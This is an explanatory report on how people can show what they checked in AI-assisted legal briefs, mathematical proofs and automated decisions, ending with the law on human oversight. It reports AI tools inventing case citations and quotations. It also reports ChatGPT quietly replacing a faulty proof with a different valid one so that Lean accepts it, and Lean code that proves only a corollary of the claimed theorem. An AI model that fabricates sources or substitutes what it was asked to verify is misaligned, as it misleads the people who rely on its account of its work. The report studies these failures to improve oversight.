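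The court concluded that Forey had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. It decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because they could not easily settle the facts. Neither possibility covers an honest mistake with a search summary. The court had seen no evidence of one, but such mistakes can happen. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court, and understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search (guestposter, 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*).

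The same judgment dealt with a claim by Hamad Al-Haroun against Qatar National Bank. The client had done the legal research using AI tools, and the solicitor relied on it. According to Pinsent Masons, the solicitor did not check the output. Linklaters reports that 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. If the solicitor had looked up five at random, the chance of finding at least one fake would have been about 93%. The number of fakes is therefore strong evidence that the solicitor had not checked even a small sample, and it doesn't depend on the solicitor's memory or honesty.

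### Checking AI with more AI

In the California case *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the lawyer Amir Mostafavi wrote first drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and submitted the results to other AI systems to check their accuracy, according to AM 1380 The Answer's *CA court hits lawyer with $10K fine for AI citations, issues warning*. *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (Mixon, 2025) identifies those systems as Claude, Gemini and Grok.

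WisBlawg (2025) recounts that the Court of Appeal found 21 of the 23 quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. Only a few of the cases did not exist, so checking that each case existed would have missed most of the fabrications. Comparing the quotations with the opinions would have exposed the problem almost at once, since two quotations picked at random had only a 1 in 253 chance of both being genuine.

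An AI assistant could expose a fabricated quotation by finding the opinion and comparing the text, so Mixon's conclusion that AI cannot verify AI is too broad. Hicks describes a way to connect AI assistants to CourtListener, a free collection of court records, so that they can look up real cases. In *Noland*, apparently none of the systems effectively checked the quotations against the opinions, and the lawyer didn't compare them either. Three further systems may therefore have added little beyond an impression that the quotations sounded right.

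The court fined Mostafavi $10,000 and ordered that the client receive the opinion, according to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion* (2025). But the court refused to award legal fees to the other side, which had not noticed the fabrications. An opponent's failure to object is therefore poor evidence that the citations are sound, even though opponents have good reason to look for mistakes.

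### When nobody can explain the error

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which a lawyer's brief cited two fictitious cases. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted not checking enough and could not explain where the cases came from, but denied using generative AI to write that section. The court did not determine their origin, but it struck out the citations and the arguments attached to them and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. It could do this without knowing where the cases came from because lawyers must verify the authorities they cite whether or not they use AI.

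That makes the court's task easier than it was in *Ayinde*, where the judges spent much of their effort on whether Forey had used AI. They needed to know that to judge her honesty, but they could establish without it that nobody had properly checked the cases. For the same reason, lists of AI errors can be more reliable as records of missed checks than of AI use. According to Newsroom America, one tracker listed *State v. Smith* as an incident caused by generative AI, although the court had not found that AI caused it.

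When several lawyers sign or file the same brief, their signatures don't show who checked which parts. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third, a local lawyer, said the brief had arrived at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors.

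A lawyer's corrections can be better evidence of how carefully they checked a draft than their explanations. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a filing did not exist, then removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* reports that a corrected brief in another matter contained more fake cases. Lawyers who have just received a specific warning have a strong reason to open every case, so errors that survive a correction suggest that their ordinary checking is weaker still.

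### Court orders that nobody checked

Judges' staff have made the same mistakes. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to draft an order from public court filings.

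According to Grassley (2025), the senator who questioned both judges, lawyers for the defendants in New Jersey pointed out quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, words wrongly attributed to their clients, and cases whose outcomes the opinion had misstated. Both judges said they had mistakenly published these drafts before the usual staff review, which has several levels and includes tools that check citations. If so, the review process could not have caught the errors, and its existence was not evidence that anyone had used it on these drafts.

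The public record did not show any of this at first. Wingate's court called the Mississippi errors "clerical" in August, and the explanation that AI was involved came in October, in reply to Grassley's questions. Both judges removed the faulty orders from public view to stop people from citing them, although the courts kept copies. Outsiders therefore depend largely on the judges' accounts of who checked what.

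Wingate has since required a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff to print every cited case from Westlaw and attach the printouts to the final draft. Attaching the cases makes it very hard to cite one that doesn't exist and lets a judge who doubts a quotation check it immediately, but it doesn't show that the second clerk read them.

### What a lawyer's signature already promises

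Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal civil case certifies, after an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. In 2023 the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case about AI-generated fake opinions, wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". The lawyers had supplied copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had generated those too, so having a copy to read did not amount to a check.

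"Reasonable" leaves open how much a lawyer has to check. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, advises that the answer depends on the AI tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all after testing the tool on a smaller set and finding its summaries accurate. Such a test is a reasonable way to estimate how often the tool goes wrong, but it leaves most of the summaries unchecked. It would be a poor way to check the citations in a brief, because there are few enough for a lawyer to open them all and a single bad case can undermine the argument.

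In the English case *Ayinde*, Sharp writes that before lawyers use AI research, they must check it against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as Al-Haroun's solicitor did.

Some American states now require verification in their court rules. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer verifies this by signing, according to State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*. LaGrone (2026) reports in *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* that the rule also covers people who represent themselves. Connecticut's judges went further in one respect by requiring people to verify evidence produced by AI as well as citations, according to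 Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

### A brief with ten citations

A lawyer could look up every case in an AI-drafted brief and still miss most of its errors. In this invented example, an associate has looked up all ten citations and done further checks on most of them. "Unchecked" means the associate has not yet done that check, and a dash means there is nothing to check.

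| Citation | Does the case exist? | Is the quotation accurate? | Does it support the point? | Is it still good law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | **No, the sentence isn't in the opinion** | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | **No, the quotation is from the dissent** | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | – | **No, it concerns a different statute** | Unchecked |
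| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No, a higher court overturned it** |
| 8 | Yes | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| 9 | Yes | – | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| 10 | **No** | – | – | – |

The associate has found five errors, and a lookup would have caught only one of them. Stopping after the lookups and deleting citation 10 would have left nine genuine cases and at least four errors in the brief. The brief would also have looked more reliable to a judge, who might reasonably take an invented case as a warning about the rest.

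How much the associate has checked depends on what counts as a part. The associate has looked up every citation but completed 28 of the 34 checks in the table (82%), including one of the four for citation 8. The associate can reasonably skip the last check on citation 6, because that citation has to be removed anyway, but should finish the checks on citations 8 and 9 before anyone signs.

Even the first column needs care, because a search can return a match for a fake case. Someone who searched only for the reference number of Forey's fake case would have found a real case about business rates. After the judge in *Mata* attached a fake opinion to the ruling, Westlaw and Lexis both briefly included the fake opinion's text as if it were genuine, according to UNC Law Library. The check should therefore confirm that the name, court, date and number all belong to the same case.

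The table also omits anything the brief doesn't cite. If the AI system left out a recent decision that goes against the client, all ten rows could be correct and the argument could still be misleading.

### A general certificate or a list?

A general certificate might read, "I have verified the authorities in this brief." The associate could sign that in good faith after deleting citation 10 and confirming that the other nine exist. A judge who later found the overturned case would have to ask what "verified" meant. Florida's wording is clearer about existence, but "accurately cited" could mean that the reference is correct, that the quotation matches, or that the case supports the point.

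An itemised certificate would have an entry for each authority, such as "Citation 2: the associate opened the opinion on Westlaw on 3 March, compared the quotation with page 412, read the surrounding section and found no later decision overturning it." As with the specific review statements that software teams can sign, a lawyer would have to invent details to falsify an entry. Before the brief reaches a court, the supervising partner could also see from the certificate which checks remain.

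Courts would need to test some of these entries. Asking for a copy of page 412 is a weak test, because a lawyer who never opened the case can print the page after receiving the request. The legal database's search history is better evidence if it shows that the associate opened the case before filing. Wingate's printouts are similar evidence, because staff have to attach them before the judge issues the order. Neither would prove that anyone read or understood the opinion.

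### Are the existing duties enough?

Some lawyers and judges see no need for special certificates. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed an AI certificate but decided in 2024 not to adopt it. It has since said that using AI "does not excuse carelessness", in a passage quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee. The courts in *Noland* and *State v. Smith* acted without a certificate, and a lawyer who ignores one duty to check may well ignore a second. Certificates required only for AI-assisted work also miss lawyers who deny or don't realise that they used AI.

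This is a good argument against general certificates, which mostly repeat what the signature already promises, but a weaker one against itemised certificates. Existing duties let a court punish a lawyer after someone finds an error, but they don't help a judge decide beforehand which of 40 genuine cases to reread. The judges in *Ayinde* also found "no shortage" of guidance, and asked heads of chambers and managing partners for practical measures to make lawyers follow it. A list of checks could be one such measure.

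Listing the result of each citation check would take time, although mostly for lawyers who aren't already checking. If noting each result takes a minute, the list for a ten-citation brief takes ten minutes on top of the reading. For a brief with 200 citations, it takes more than three hours, which the client may have to pay for. A court could reduce this work by requiring details only for the authorities that matter most to the argument, or by having lawyers keep the list and produce it if someone challenges a citation.

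### Proving a check without exposing the client

Records of checking can also reveal confidential work. A lawyer's notes may explain why a case is risky for the client or which argument the lawyer decided to drop. In *Ayinde*, the emails that cleared Hussain became available only after privilege was waived. Without the waiver, the court might have gone on believing that she wrote the message about cosmetic errors. Clients won't always agree to waive privilege, even when doing so would clear an innocent person.

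Saved conversations with an AI system are riskier evidence than notes. A federal court in New York has ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026). Courts may treat a lawyer's own research differently, but if a lawyer keeps a full transcript to prove they checked a draft, an opponent might get to read it.

An itemised certificate can avoid most of this problem by leaving out the reasoning. The brief already shows which cases it cites, so an opponent learns little useful from the date someone opened a case or the page they compared. The column on whether a case supports the point is more sensitive, because an honest entry might be "yes, but only weakly". The lawyer could certify which pages they read and keep that judgement in a private note. If a dispute arose, a judge could inspect the note without showing it to the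 other side.

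## How can researchers show what they verified in AI-assisted work?

Mathematicians can leave much of the work of checking a proof to a computer. They write the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called a proof checker tests every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes this as exhaustive checking at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. AI systems can now write the formal version, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own results.

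A proof checker catches nearly every invalid step, which no human reviewer can match. But it checks only what it is given, and an AI system may give it a statement that differs from what the mathematician meant.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, distinguish three parts of a check. The claim is what the author states in the paper. The artefact is what the computer runs, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script. The verdict is the tool's output, such as "proof accepted". A proof checker ensures that the verdict on the artefact is correct, but it can't confirm that the artefact matches the claim.

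The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as a statement about all natural numbers a, b and c. That statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

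In this case the proof checker would still protect the author, because it would reject any attempted proof of the false statement. It would not help if a slip made the theorem too easy to prove. For example, a theorem about "every natural number below zero" is true whatever it asserts, because there are no such numbers, and a proof checker would correctly accept a proof of it.

### A valid proof of a wrong argument

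Even if the formal theorem is the right one, its proof may not be the author's. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true theorem with a faulty proof. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised this expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factorisation equals −1. They asked ChatGPT to turn the argument into a proof that Lean would accept, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). An author who saw only that Lean accepted the proof would think it had confirmed the faulty argument.

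This happens because an AI system can keep revising its translation until Lean accepts it. Nothing in that process rewards the system for keeping the author's reasoning, and if that reasoning is wrong, the system has to replace it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. One step of the written proof controls the derivatives of one function using four extra derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean result is weaker because it needs five. The Lean proof still reaches the main theorem, but it doesn't check the written step. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the step is wrong.

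Eigner and colleagues call an artefact statement-faithful if it establishes exactly what the author claimed, and argument-faithful if it also follows the author's argument. Statement-faithfulness is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a reader who plans to reuse a step from the written proof also needs argument-faithfulness.

A correct formal proof is some evidence that the written proof is also correct, so Bastounis and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that it is none. Suppose 20% of written proofs are wrong, and half of those reach a false conclusion. Once Lean has shown that a theorem is true, the chance that its written proof is wrong falls from 20% to about 11%, because this rules out the proofs with false conclusions. The remaining proofs may still contain faulty arguments.

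They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem, so no automatic translator can be right every time. But an expert can confirm that a short formal statement matches what its author meant.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release consisted of a four-page note and Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper because written versions ran to more than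 250,000 pages. The code has about 17 million lines, which would take 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day.

Nobody had to do that to establish that the hypothesis is true. Buzzard had just published four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, answered yes to all four.

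| Question | How the communities answered it | What could have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what the Riemann hypothesis says? | Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it | The proof is of a different theorem |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | Parts are missing or broken |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the statement with the theorem proved | The code proves something similar |
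| Is the proof valid? | Several independent proof checkers tested it | A bug in one checker lets a false step through |

Only the first answer relied on people understanding mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported on the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared, so it is very unlikely that anyone adjusted the statement's wording to suit the proof.

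The other answers relied on computers, but people had to choose the tools and interpret the results. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes an outside check in which Claude Code ran the tools on a university's servers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, the assumptions it takes without proof. A second proof checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the results depend on. Although Claude Code was checking Claude's own proof, Rubinstein published the scripts, so anyone can repeat the check without relying on Claude's account of it. Other people's checks reached the same result.

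These checks don't explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, but the guide relies on 13 numbered hypotheses that it doesn't fully prove. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls belief in a Lean-verified result "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He doesn't claim to know a result is true until he has studied its proof.

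Friedman is right that most people have to take the verdict on trust, but it is easier to test than a reviewer's approval because anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the check. Even experts may lack the computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

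The Riemann hypothesis was also an easy case for the first question, because Mathlib already contained the statement. But the company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, and that statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because many mistakes would make the statement false and therefore impossible to prove. However, a proof would not reveal a mistake that made the statement easier to prove, as with the numbers below zero.

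### Checking 719 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 AI-generated manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Eigner and colleagues report that about 42% of the top-line results had Lean formalisations, and that OpenAI warned of possible problems in the others. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 14 more proofs had needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics. They also wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

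None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. This is weak evidence that formalisation prevented errors, because about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, and three picked at random would all lack it about one time in six.

By November, Buzzard had found that around 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader could easily assume it did, much as a colleague might assume that a GitHub approval covers the migration.

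Comparing the statements would be a good use of limited human time. At an hour each, an expert could compare all 290 in about 36 working days. Refereeing all 719 manuscripts would take one person about six and a half years at two days each, which is optimistic for new mathematics.

### A procedure for matching checks to claims

Eigner and colleagues propose a framework for checking AI-produced research in bulk. It starts with a list of claims in the author's exact words, frozen before any tool runs so that nobody can quietly replace a hard claim with an easier one. Several tools that work in different ways then check each claim. An AI system writes each tool's code from the frozen wording, never from another tool's code, because copying would spread a misreading to all of them. It also translates each piece of code back into a plain sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for a=2,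 b=3 only", to compare with the claim.

The next stage is a fidelity audit, which checks whether each artefact matches its claim. Part of the audit is to change one assumption, constant or data item and run the check again. If the check still passes when the change should have mattered, it wasn't testing that item. This is a practical version of asking whether the six-minute reviewer would have done anything differently if the migration had lost the phone numbers.

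The audit gives each claim one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The audit found no difference from the claim | Lean proves the author's theorem by the author's argument |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | ChatGPT's proof about x³ − x² − x + 1 |
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something else | Lean code that proves a corollary instead of the main theorem |
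| Undecided | Nobody can yet tell whether the two match | A claim with two possible readings |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | A proof with a step that nobody can complete |

If several verdicts apply, the audit reports the worst one. "Statement changed" ranks worst because readers would take the result as an answer to the author's question.

An AI system can carry out the audit, but a person makes the decisions at four points:

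1. Before the run, the person states the claims and what would count as success.
2. After the tools finish, the person reviews how the system interpreted any ambiguous wording.
3. After the audit, the person decides what to do about each mismatch.
4. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and settles doubtful entries in the record of who did what.

That record, the dialog report, lists the moments when the research changed direction and attributes each contribution to the human or the AI. It quotes the person's own words and counts how often each corrected the other. It gives no overall percentage for the AI's share because one conceptual correction and thousands of lines of generated code can't be measured in the same unit.

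So far, Eigner and colleagues have reported one small run, on two claims. All three tools confirmed the first, that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. The second was that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ, for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. When the system tested both readings, two tools refuted the exact one and proved the rounded one, while the third was inconclusive on both. Only the author can say which reading they meant.

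Eigner and colleagues ran only the first stage of checking. They didn't run the audit or produce a dialog report, so nobody knows how many mismatches the framework would catch or how much time it would take. The same AI system also wrote the code for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way in all three. The four decision points are approvals, which people can give without thinking. If each of the 719 manuscripts had ten claims and one claim in ten needed a decision, a person would face 719 decisions, probably enough to cause approval fatigue.

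### What an AI-use statement can show

Some journals require authors to state how they used AI, but readers often learn little from these statements about what the authors checked. Eigner and colleagues disclose that an AI assistant drafted their paper and that they "reviewed and revised" it. They add that the numbers in their example came from the record of the run, so a reader knows where to check them. But "reviewed" could mean that they compared every sentence with its source or that they read the draft once for style.

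Suppose mathematicians wrote in a paper that AI had supplied the main ideas, and that they had checked and simplified the proof. Readers would learn that the mathematicians take credit for the checking but not for the ideas. The simplifying would also be some evidence of checking, because it is hard to simplify a proof correctly without following it. The statement would be even more useful if it included who had checked which steps.

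Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, describe how a teaching assistant checked AI-generated study materials for an economics course. The teaching assistant compared every item with the lecture slides and readings, looking for diagrams and models with terms the course didn't use, definitions that differed from the slides, examples that were too hard or too easy, and quiz answers that the slides and readings didn't support. Readers can see that this was a check for departures from the course materials, which could have missed a mistake in the slides themselves. The students saw only the label "AI-generated and academically verified", which omits these details.

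A checklist can prompt authors to report details they might not volunteer. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, include a completed copy of GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural research that uses language models. They studied how ten models rate the feelings that go with winning or losing money, and Claude helped with their code and manuscript. They answered a question about human oversight by saying that "the authors" had reviewed and approved all of Claude's output. They specified that the first author had done this alone only in response to a later item, about how many people reviewed the output and how independently.

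That answer is candid and much more useful than the first, but it covers all the code at once. The first author read all the code and compared its results with expected ones "where needed", so a reader can't tell which parts got the stronger check.

### Data, code and references

A proof checker can't confirm an experiment's conclusion, but researchers can still check whether each artefact matches its claim. Eigner and colleagues describe a second set of tools, for statistics, that runs an analysis in two programming languages and compares the results number by number. Agreement shows that the calculation is right for that data file and analysis plan, but not that the file or the plan was the right one to use.

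A paper might report excluding 12 of 200 participants for failing an attention test, while its AI-written script also drops another 17 who left their age blank. Rerunning the calculation, even in a second programming language, would give the same average for the remaining 171 people and would not reveal that the paper describes a study of 188. Counting the rows would reveal the difference in a minute.

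Marks and Vollberg's study shows why researchers should keep the raw data. Their program usually took the last number in a model's reply as its rating. One model sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so the program recorded a number from the explanation instead. The first author had spot-checked rows during data collection, but only a later scripted audit of about 93,000 stored ratings identified the errors systematically. The researchers could correct the errors because they had saved the replies.

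The researchers hadn't saved replies that the program couldn't use. Unusable replies and failed requests left 33 ratings and 39 choices missing, about 0.1% of each. So few missing rows are unlikely to change the results, but nobody can now read the discarded replies to see what went wrong.

Spot checks, like audits of approved work, are more informative when authors report how many rows they examined. Authors can test analysis code by running it on simulated data with a known answer, which is similar to planting an error.

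As with legal citations, researchers have to check that each reference exists and that it supports the sentence that cites it. They also have to check whether the paper found the result itself or repeated it from an earlier study.

The authors of the imaginary study could replace "we reviewed all AI output" with a short list.

| Part | What the authors could report | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
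| Exclusions | "Author A compared every excluded record with the rule in the plan" | Whether the rule was sensible |
| Analysis code | "Author B ran it on simulated data with a true difference of 5 points and got 5.1" | Cases that the simulation left out |
| Main result | "Author A recalculated it from the raw data without seeing the AI's code" | Whether the raw data are accurate |
| References | "Author B opened 31 of the 40 and found the supporting passage in each" | The other nine |

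The last row shows nine unopened references, so it may look worse than a general statement that the authors reviewed everything. If journals reject papers for such disclosures, authors will learn to write the general statement instead. An editor would do better to ask someone to open those nine references before publication.

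## What evidence does a claim of meaningful human oversight need?

When a company announces that "a human reviews every AI-written change", readers can't tell where to look for unchecked work, as they can when an author admits to nine unopened references. People usually call human oversight meaningful if the overseer is informed, has authority and can change the outcome. The six-minute reviewer arguably met all three conditions, since they had the code in front of them and could have refused to approve it, but the migration still went unchecked.

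### What the law asks for

Laws on human oversight mostly cover high-risk uses of AI and decisions about individuals, so they wouldn't normally apply to a database migration. But they show how much evidence of checking lawmakers have asked for.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Most of these requirements concern what overseers are able to do. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the article as requiring only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present.

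The high-risk rules don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them in July 2026, days before most were due to take effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Some recent work, including the review by Chaturvedi and colleagues, still gives the old date of 2 August 2026.

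Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires an actual check in only one case, when a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces on CCTV to a database. The organisation using the system can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Article 12 requires these systems to log who verified a match, but not what they compared.

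A second verifier adds less than one might expect if both people find the same matches difficult. Ghanem uses a standard result about software failures that also applies here:

chance that both miss an error = first miss rate × second miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two people struggle with the same cases. Suppose each misses 40% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, 16% of false matches get past both people. But if each misses 10% of an easy half and 70% of a hard half, and their mistakes are unrelated within each half, 25% get past both.

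The word "effectively" may also require more than abilities. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a provider can't comply just by warning overseers about automation bias, because the warning has to work. Compliance tests could be weaker than that. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes checking whether an operator can take control at any time and whether operators are able to supervise and intervene. A company could pass both checks even if its operators never look at the output. Official technical standards may settle the matter, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management.

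The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, focuses more on what happened in a particular decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about them. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. According to the National Law Review, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

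Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if a person had real power to decide otherwise. A company could therefore comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. Article 22 of the GDPR requires more than the ability to check, but doesn't specify what would prove that somebody checked. Article 24 requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, but doesn't specify how. Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision.

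A lender could get better evidence by showing the same test applications to different loan officers, with a good score for some and a bad score for others. If officers approve 85% of applications with good scores and 15% of those with bad scores, they rely heavily on the score. If the rates are 55% and 45%, other information matters more. This experiment measures how much officers rely on the score, but not whether they are right to do so.

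*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that well-run monitoring under Article 14 may protect people better than requiring a person to take part in every decision, as Article 22 seems to do.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Most of the Act's key data protection changes were in force by February 2026, according to a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on automated profiling. The test depends on what people did, but the definition doesn't list the evidence they need.

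Earlier AI guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), came closer to asking for evidence. It warned that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* reported that the ICO intended to update its guidance in spring 2026, and advised organisations to watch for regulations defining "meaningful". *Humans in the lead* (2026), non-binding advice from the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, says that review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

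### Can oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues that such policies can do harm. Green surveyed 41 of them and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they can't. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. They help governments justify using faulty algorithms and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

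Suppose an algorithm that stops benefit payments to suspected fraudsters would wrongly accuse 200 people a year, so a council rejects it. The supplier then adds a caseworker who must approve each accusation, and the council buys it. If the caseworker catches 20% of the wrong accusations, 160 people a year still lose money they are entitled to. The promise of oversight has then made things worse, because the council would not have bought the system without it. If the caseworker catches 95%, ten people a year lose money, and the purchase may be defensible. The council can't tell which case applies until somebody measures the caseworker's detection rate.

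Green is right that nobody should assume oversight works, but the claim that people can't oversee AI is too general. In *Looks Fine to Me*, for instance, people got much better at fixing a coding agent's silent errors after seeing their first results. How well people oversee AI depends on the task, the error and how the organisation sets up the work.

Johann Laux, who wants to improve oversight, argued in 2023 that institutions should plan for overseers to be fallible, much as democracies plan for fallible officials. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias. They also point out that the AI Act explicitly requires only providers to make overseers aware of this bias, although the organisation using the system controls the overseers' workload, training and working conditions. An overseer with six minutes per case may know about automation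 bias but have no time to counter it.

Green also wants evidence that the proposed oversight works, but wants agencies to produce it, and get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do while nobody knows whether oversight works, and Green would keep the algorithm out of use during that time. That seems the better rule for a decision that could stop someone's benefits, because the people who would suffer from weak oversight have no say in how the agency designs it.

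### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether oversight meets the AI Act's requirements. An auditor can use a checklist covering, for example, whether the overseer is trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect bad outputs and correctly override them.

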